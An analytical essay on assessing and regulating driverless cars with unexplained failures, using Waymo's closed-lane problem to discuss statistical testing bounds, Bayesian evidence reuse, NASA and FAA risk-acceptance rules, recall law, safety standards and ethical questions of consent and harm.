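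One precaution is to wait a full year so that the sample includes every season. At the current mileage, a year gives about 200 million miles, which is enough to show a tenfold cut in this example, provided most of those miles would have exposed the failure if it were still there. But a company would seldom leave its software unchanged for that long.

### New software

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles before the August 2025 release that introduced one of its school bus problems, so those miles were not evidence about the mechanism behind that problem.

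If a company replaces its software every six weeks, a fleet like Waymo's drives about 24 million miles on each version. Even with no failures, the bound on that version's failure rate never gets below one per 8 million miles. A bigger fleet or less frequent releases would lower the bound, but a company with an unexplained failure has good reasons to keep changing its software.

Waymo combines all its releases in the crash comparison. It says that splitting the miles by release would make the results less certain, that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown, and that researchers on other safety technology also pool different versions. The reduction in crashes with serious injuries has been steady, at 92 per cent in Waymo's earlier update, 94 per cent at the end of March 2026 and 95 per cent at the end of June. So there is no sign that new releases have made the cars much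 more dangerous overall.

Such a total is slow to show a change in safety, however. If four or five releases each tripled the rate of serious crashes and stayed in service for 10 million miles, together they would cause on average one extra serious crash, too few to notice in the total. The steady record is therefore better evidence about how Waymo develops and checks software in general than about any one release.

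Researchers have tried to use the trend across releases instead. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted statistical models of improving software to 51 months of Waymo's public road tests, in which human drivers sometimes had to take over. Such models can describe how quickly a system has been improving. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that reliability does not necessarily improve with every release, and that each version still needs some road testing.

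### Using earlier evidence after a change

Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for finding a defensible middle ground between discarding all the miles driven before each change, which seems wasteful, and counting them as if nothing had changed, which is reckless.

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Hardly anyone can justify a complete set of starting probabilities. In the conservative version, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The assessor then uses the set of starting probabilities that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic answer.

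Return to the failure that used to occur once in 5 million miles. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any driving, that the remedy has cut the rate at least a hundredfold, to one in 500 million or less. The company wants to claim a tenfold cut, to one in 50 million. In the worst case that fits the assessor's belief, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is exactly one in 500 million and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above one in 50 million. After *n* million miles without a failure, confidence in the claim is

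C = 0.9e^(−n/500) / (0.9e^(−n/500) + 0.1e^(−n/50))

It reaches 95 per cent after about 42 million miles. The same calculation for other starting beliefs gives:

| Confidence in the remedy before driving | Miles needed for 95% confidence in a tenfold cut | Weeks at 4 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 42 million | 10 |
| 80% | 87 million | 22 |
| 50% | 164 million | 41 |

Strong prior confidence reduces the driving needed by more than half a year, but even odds do not reduce it below the 150 million miles required by the simple 3/*N* bound. Knowing the cause helps to justify strong prior confidence. Engineers who had reproduced the failure, removed its cause and seen the failure stop might well defend 90 per cent. It is hard to see what would justify so high a number if they had changed several things in the hope that one of them would work.

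The method can also apply evidence from one setting to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven through the winter in one city and now faces the summer there with the same software. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. The company wants to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. For that claim, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much support as 120 summer scenarios without one.

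That is a large discount, even though the assessor was fairly sure summer would be no worse. More winter driving would not help much, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two seasons are alike.

The 90 per cent in the example is based on a count of adverse scenarios, such as rain or darkness in heavy traffic, which made up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving. Counting these scenarios is sensible for failures in general, but an unexplained failure might have a trigger that nobody has listed as adverse. If the trigger is low sun on a dry road, the failure could be more common in summer. Similarly, a new city may have less rain and simpler junctions than the old one but mark its roadworks in a way that triggers the failure.

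Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the question of software changes for future work. Salako and Muhammad mention earlier studies that carry evidence over to an improved vehicle, but this also requires some reason to believe the new version is at least as good as the old.

### How far the numbers can go

The argument that testing cannot prove very high reliability is older than driverless cars. Two 1993 papers made it about software in aircraft and other systems where a failure could kill many people. In one of them, Butler and Finelli considered requirements as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*N* rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system and 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night.

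Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no useful knowledge and sees a system run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about even. A fleet with 15 million failure-free miles would have about an even chance of another 15 million. To expect a billion hours without a failure, an assessor would need to have seen roughly a billion already or have strong evidence of another kind.

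Companies that deploy in stages rely on this sort of reasoning whether or not they do the calculation. They begin with a few cars, and if nothing goes wrong, they use that experience to justify adding more. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that they consider it inevitable and offer a conservative Bayesian method for limiting the risk at each stage. Small stages also give a company more time to notice the first failure and stop, an advantage that the 3/*N* rule does not show. If a remedy has done nothing, 15 million miles of testing will bring three failures on average, whatever the size of the fleet, but a small fleet takes longer to drive those miles.

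Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent better than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, because a small improvement is much harder to detect than a large one.

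The standard for cars, one death in 92 million miles, is equivalent to one in about 3.7 million hours at 25 mph. The aircraft standard of one in a billion hours is roughly 270 times as strict. Operating experience can therefore settle questions about robotaxis that it could never settle about flight controls. Waymo now drives 275 million miles in about 69 weeks.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. A rough check is possible using Teoh and colleagues' figures for human drivers, about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If none of Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or death was fatal, its cars are very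 probably less deadly than the average driver on those roads. If all three were fatal, the evidence is weak, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 per cent of the time.

Such figures are hard to keep up to date. Companies other than Waymo do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates, and Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of crash narratives by hand. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the federal data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

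None of the 24 reported entries into closed lanes caused a known collision, so a better crash database would not be enough to assess the closed-lane failure. An outsider who wanted to test Waymo's next remedy would need to know how many freeway closures the cars had passed, how those closures differed, and which software version each car was running. Waymo publishes none of this.

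## When an unexplained failure is accepted: rules and reasons

Most spacecraft fly only once, so their engineers cannot build up an operating record as a taxi fleet does. If a part fails in a ground test and nobody can find out why, someone must decide before launch whether to fly it anyway. NASA has written rules for that decision. Aircraft and car regulators have rules for similar decisions, and may let a maker go ahead even if it cannot explain a failure.

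### Two ratings for one failure

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds planetary probes, give each problem report two ratings. NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes the method. The effect rating runs from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) and reflects what the failure would have done to the mission in flight. Engineers ignore any backup equipment when they choose it. The other rating combines the cause and the correction:

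| Rating | Cause | Correction | Red Flag if the effect is 2 or 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Effective and verified | No |
| 2 | Unknown | Considered effective against the symptom | No |
| 3 | Known | Doubtful, or treats only the symptom | Yes |
| 4 | Unknown | Doubtful | Yes |

A Red Flag means that the project manager must personally accept the remaining risk. A serious failure gets one if the correction is in doubt, even when the cause is known. An unexplained failure with a trusted correction therefore does not get one.

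As an invented example, suppose that a probe's radio transmitter shuts off once during a test in a vacuum chamber. It restarts when the engineers switch it off and on, then runs for 200 hours without trouble. They never find the cause. The probe carries a spare transmitter, and the engineers add a timer that restarts the main one if it goes silent for ten minutes. The decision then goes as follows:

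1. Losing the transmitter could end the mission, and the spare does not count, so the effect rating is 3.
2. The timer shortens a shutdown but does not prevent one. The cause is unknown and the failure could recur, so the other rating is 4.
3. The two ratings together make the report a Red Flag. The engineers write a statement of the symptom, the possible effect on the mission, the correction and the reasons for accepting the risk.
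4. The project manager decides whether to sign. If the manager signs, the report can close and the probe can fly, but the risk comes up again at later reviews, including the one before launch.

If the engineers had instead installed a transmitter of a different design, they might have argued that the symptom could not return. The rating would then be 2, and the project manager would not have to sign. But it is hard to be sure that a correction prevents a failure whose cause is unknown. The 200 hours without a shutdown are little help, since by the 3/*N* rule they cannot rule out a rate of one shutdown every 67 hours.

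Engineers may also rate their own corrections too generously. At JPL, system engineers review every report with an unknown cause, and reliability specialists then check the ratings. On one mission, the specialists changed the risk ratings of 25 per cent of the contractors' reports, and about a quarter of those involved major issues, according to NASA's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*.

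Goddard Space Flight Center, another NASA centre, has become stricter about unknown causes. In 1996 it used almost the same ratings as JPL. According to NASA's *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996), a failure with rating 2 might recur but did not get a Red Flag. (The instructions for the form, in the same document, describe rating 2 as leaving no possibility of recurrence.) Under the newer guidance in Leitner's *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (2019), a problem is a Red Flag whenever engineers cannot determine or correct the root cause, or cannot reproduce the failure. The replaced transmitter would therefore get one too. The investigators have to list the explanations they still consider possible and state plainly that they could not do what they were asked to do, but the project can still launch.

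Goddard's newer rule suits a failure like Waymo's better. If Waymo had used JPL's ratings in June 2026 and trusted its new software, it could have rated the closed-lane failure 2 at worst, and nobody would have had to sign for the risk. After the autumn incidents, the correction was clearly in doubt, so the rating would have been 3 or 4 whether or not Waymo knew the cause.

How much is unknown also matters. Hecht's guide for the US space industry, *Failure Review Board Guidance Document* (2011), gives the example of a bad solder joint. Investigators who find the joint but not the reason it was bad still don't know the root cause, but they have narrowed the possible causes to a manageable number. They would be in a much worse position if they had never found the joint. For failures where investigators have not found even the immediate fault, Hecht recommends a review by senior people from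 outside the project, such as chief engineers and vice-presidents. He also warns that stopping an investigation early may mean having to correct every possible cause. Boeing later tried to do this with the 787 battery.

A NASA project manager who signs a Red Flag mostly risks the project's own spacecraft, whereas a company that accepts the same kind of risk on a freeway endangers other people's lives.

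### Flying on an interim directive

The FAA can act before anyone knows the cause of a failure. It issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to operators, when it finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. In November 2025, an engine and the structure holding it to the wing came off a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and the aircraft crashed. Within days the FAA prohibited MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected them by a method it approved. It stated in the directive that the cause was still under investigation.

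When the FAA expects to learn more, it calls the directive an interim action. The directive may ground the aircraft, as one did with the 787 until Boeing had redesigned the battery, or require repeated inspections or a new procedure for pilots. Once there is a permanent remedy, the FAA can replace the interim directive with a final one.

An interim directive is only as effective as the mitigation it requires. After a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA issued an interim directive telling pilots what to do if a false angle-of-attack reading made the aircraft repeatedly push its nose down, while Boeing worked on new software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a correction the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. That is one every few years over several decades, so waiting some months for the software could look tolerable. In March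 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of false reading, killing all 157 people on board.

By then engineers understood the mechanism well enough to describe it in the directive. The mitigation failed anyway, because it depended on pilots diagnosing the problem and responding correctly in a short time, amid several other warnings. After Qantas flight 72, Airbus had asked much less of crews, who only had to switch off a faulty unit.

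### Proving a defect by counting failures

US courts have decided what happens when a car maker and the government cannot agree on why a part fails. The main case involved roughly 200,000 General Motors pickup trucks from the 1960s with a type of wheel that sometimes broke. The government submitted sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 broken wheels, and a statistician projected that the count would have reached 1,503 if every owner known to have had a failure had been contacted. Government engineers suspected a manufacturing defect. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, for example with heavy campers.

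The trial court held that so many failures were a defect in themselves, whatever their cause. On appeal, in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Leventhal (1975) rejected that view, along with GM's argument that only failures within its weight limits counted. He held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, which includes foreseeable misuse. Failures from ordinary wear do not count. If the part is meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government can make its case from the number of failures "without making any showing of cause". The maker can then try to prove that the failures came from unforeseeable gross abuse or neglect.

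Leventhal sent the case back because some of the owners' statements described heavily overloaded trucks. He thought the government might still win. The plate GM had fixed to each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although trucks with these wheels were rated for only 5,500 to 6,700.

Under this ruling, known as the Wheels case, a maker cannot avoid a recall just because nobody has explained the failures. Uncertainty about the cause tends to count against the maker. GM's defence would not help Waymo much, because Waymo owns and operates its cars and has no customers who could overload or neglect them.

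The failures themselves still need good evidence. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted the broken wheels in its earlier GM case with evidence of failure that was only circumstantial. A video of a car driving between cones into a closed lane is much like a broken wheel. A series of sudden stops is probably closer to the later case, because someone has to infer from them that the software misjudged the road.

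The ruling helps a regulator establish a defect, for which a few dozen failures may be enough. It does not help a manufacturer show that a remedy works. Establishing a tenfold improvement can take 150 million miles without a failure.

### What a recall report has to contain

A US car maker must report a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) requires the report to identify the vehicles that may have the defect, estimate what share of them do, describe the defect and its risk, give a chronology of the events that led to the determination, and describe the remedy. It does not require the report to state the cause. The maker must update the report if it learns more about which vehicles are affected or changes the remedy, but it does not have to update the description of the defect.

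The "Description of the cause" field on NHTSA's form therefore goes beyond what the 2015 regulation requires. NHTSA also asked for the cause on an older form, *Safety Defect and Noncompliance Report for Equipment*. According to *Part II Navigating NHTSA*, a guide for car companies by the law firm Honigman, the agency wants makers to file even if they do not yet know the root cause. The guide also notes that lawsuits often follow a recall, and advises makers to describe the defect accurately without being "overexpansive". That gives a company's lawyers a reason to leave the field empty even if its engineers know the cause.

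The empty fields in Waymo's three filings are not evidence that the company was unaware of the causes. The school bus filing that NHTSA published describes a mechanism under another heading, and the freeway filing does so more briefly. Only the flood filing gives no mechanism, and NHTSA did not ask for one in its reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

A good reason not to require the cause in a recall filing is that makers who had to find it first would warn owners later. But Waymo owns all the recalled cars, so it has no other owners to warn, and the filing is one of the few places where the public can learn what went wrong. NHTSA could ask companies like Waymo to state whether they know the cause, suspect one or have no explanation, which would take one line and would not delay the filing.

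### Standards for automated driving

The main standards for automated driving require makers to look for hazards they do not know about. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that can occur when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system misreads an unusual scene. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Engineers reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting where and how the system is used, and they look for unknown ones through testing and driving. Before release, they have to argue that the risk from both is acceptably low, and they must keep monitoring the system afterwards.

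An unexplained failure does not fit clearly into any one of these groups. Waymo has known since April 2026 that freeway closures are hazardous for its cars. If it does not know what distinguishes the closures its cars mishandle, it knows the general hazard but not the specific scenarios.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the maker to write a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The maker must also choose measurements that would show if part of the argument were wrong. For example, a company might claim that its cars enter closed lanes no more than once in 50 million miles. If they did so eight times in five weeks, the claim would be false and the company would have to revise its argument, even if it could not explain the failures.

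The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires that they be free of unreasonable risk, with one death per 10 million hours of operation as a rough guide. At 25 mph that is one death in 250 million miles, compared with one in 92 million for American drivers in the RAND calculation. Makers must also monitor their vehicles in service and report serious incidents to the authorities. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, imposes similar duties.

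Under these standards and regulations, whether a system is acceptable depends mainly on the risk that remains. California's DMV took a similar approach when it made evidence of safe behaviour the condition for lifting its freeway ban. This approach is close to premise 1 of the argument for substitution, that expected harm is what matters. Whether expected harm *should* be what matters is an ethical question.

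### The argument from medicine

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended this way of judging in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argued that accuracy should matter more than explanation in AI systems that help doctors diagnose and treat patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the last century, and how it works is still uncertain. Evidence that patients did better justified both treatments.

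Convincing explanations have also led doctors astray. In the 1980s, many gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because such heartbeats were associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. Doctors had a plausible reason to expect the drugs to save lives, but they needed a trial that counted deaths to find out whether they did.

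An unexplained failure is more like a drug's unexplained side effect than the unexplained benefits of aspirin and lithium, so clozapine is a closer comparison. In 1975, several patients in Finland died after clozapine destroyed most of their infection-fighting white blood cells. In 1989 the FDA approved the drug for people with severe schizophrenia whom other drugs had not helped, on condition that they had regular blood tests. If the white cell count fell too far, the doctor stopped the drug. Among the first 11,555 American patients, 73 had this severe loss of white cells and two died. Scientists still do not fully understand why clozapine causes it. In 2025 the FDA ended the programme that enforced the tests, though it still recommends them.

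In the terms used for driverless cars, the blood test is a monitor and stopping the drug is the fallback. The test measures the white cells directly, so it works even if no one knows why they disappear, and the count usually falls slowly enough for the doctor to act. When a car may be about to enter a closed lane, there is much less time to act, and nothing on board can detect the danger as reliably as a blood test can detect a falling count.

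### Software changes and molecules do not

Clozapine is the same molecule today as it was in 1990, whereas Waymo may change its software several times a year. Opponents of London's argument can therefore say that a long record justifies using a drug but not a driving system.

When a drug company puts the same substance into a new tablet, it doesn't have to repeat every trial, but it has to show that the new tablet delivers the drug to the blood much as the old one did. A regulator could ask for similar evidence with each software release, but it would be harder to provide, because no single measurement of a driving network is as informative as the level of a drug in the blood. A drug can also become less effective without changing, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Doctors respond by monitoring resistance and changing prescriptions, often without first working out how each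 strain became resistant.

The objection shows that evidence about software goes out of date quickly, which is a problem for premise 4, but it does not show that the decision to use the software should depend on anything other than expected harm.

A more important difference is that the evidence for drugs usually comes from randomised trials. These can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows how, because chance alone decides who receives it. Waymo's remedies have gone to every car, so anyone judging them has to compare the periods before and after each remedy, which may differ in weather, roadworks and other conditions.

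A company could instead install a remedy in half its cars, chosen at random. If the remedy did nothing, each later failure would be equally likely in either half, and five independent failures would all happen in the untreated half only about 3 per cent of the time. Such a result would be good evidence that the remedy helps, even if the cause were still unknown. But the company would have to leave half its cars without the remedy while it waited for the failures. This might be acceptable with trained drivers at the wheel, or for a failure that seldom hurts anyone.

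### Bystanders have not agreed to the risk

A patient told of clozapine's danger can weigh it against the hope of getting better and refuse the drug, but a road worker cannot refuse the risk from passing cars and usually gains nothing from a passenger's quicker trip.

One reply is that nobody asks road workers whether they accept human drivers either. About 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones, although most of them are drivers and passengers. If driverless cars enter closed lanes less often than human drivers do, workers are safer with more driverless cars on the road. Waymo seems to have considered this kind of comparison for school buses. Its Safety Board had information on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but still decided on the 2025 software recall.

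This reply works only if the people exposed to the failure are themselves safer. Suppose that replacing human drivers prevents 100 serious injuries a year among passengers and pedestrians but causes five more among road workers. There are 95 fewer serious injuries overall, so premise 1 supports the change. The workers could still reasonably object that they are bearing more risk so that other people can be safer and the company can profit.

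The company could answer the workers by reducing their risk to its previous level, perhaps by staying away from closures or paying for more crash-cushion trucks. If it can't, it should not make the decision alone. A public authority can't consent for each worker, but it can hear from them and refuse or withdraw a permit. Premise 1 therefore needs the condition that a lower total should not come from putting more risk on people who have no say and get nothing in return.

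### What a company owes the people it harms

Suppose a driverless car kills a road worker, and the company tells the family that it knew its cars sometimes entered closed lanes but never found out why. Many people would feel the family deserved a better answer, even if the company's cars were safer than human drivers overall.

Human drivers often cannot explain their failures either. A driver who hits a motorcyclist may say that he looked and did not see him, and nobody may ever learn why. Unlike the driver, the company knew about the failure beforehand and chose to keep operating, so it can at least explain that choice. It can say what it had observed, how often it expected the failure, which mitigations it relied on and who accepted the remaining risk. JPL's engineers have to write down much of this for a Red Flag. The maker of the Therac-25, by contrast, told hospitals that its changes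 had made the machine vastly safer, although it was not sure what had caused the overdose in Hamilton.

The company could also compensate the family without making them prove what went wrong inside the software. The Wheels case was about recalls, not compensation, but if the government can prove a defect without identifying its cause, it would be odd to require a bereaved family to identify it.

These replies answer only part of the objection. Not knowing the cause of a failure is tolerable only while the company is still trying to find it. Once a company has permission to operate with an unexplained failure, it has less reason to spend money explaining it. A regulator could grant permission for a limited period, as the FAA's interim directives are meant to do, and ask at each renewal what the company has learned.

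### The harm done by waiting

Keeping a safer system off the road also hurts people, though they can't be identified. On city streets, Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.8 expected from human drivers. Suppose all its cars stopped for a week and human drivers took over the trips. If half of the fleet's 4 million weekly miles are driven empty and would not need replacing, human drivers would cover the other 2 million and have about 7.6 injury crashes. Waymo would have had about 2.7 in its 4 million. The pause would add about five injury crashes a week, or about 250 if the search for a failure's cause kept the cars off the road for a year.

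This estimate is rough, because some passengers would otherwise take a bus or stay at home, and the human benchmark may be too high. Even so, a regulator who demands an explanation before allowing any driverless service should have to say why waiting for one justifies that many injuries.

But a system can be safer on average and still do badly on some roads, and a company can often stop driving on those roads while continuing on the rest. The 250 injuries would result from stopping the whole service. They are a strong reason not to take every Waymo car off the road because of the closed-lane failure, but a much weaker reason to let the cars back onto freeways, where the company has no comparable record.
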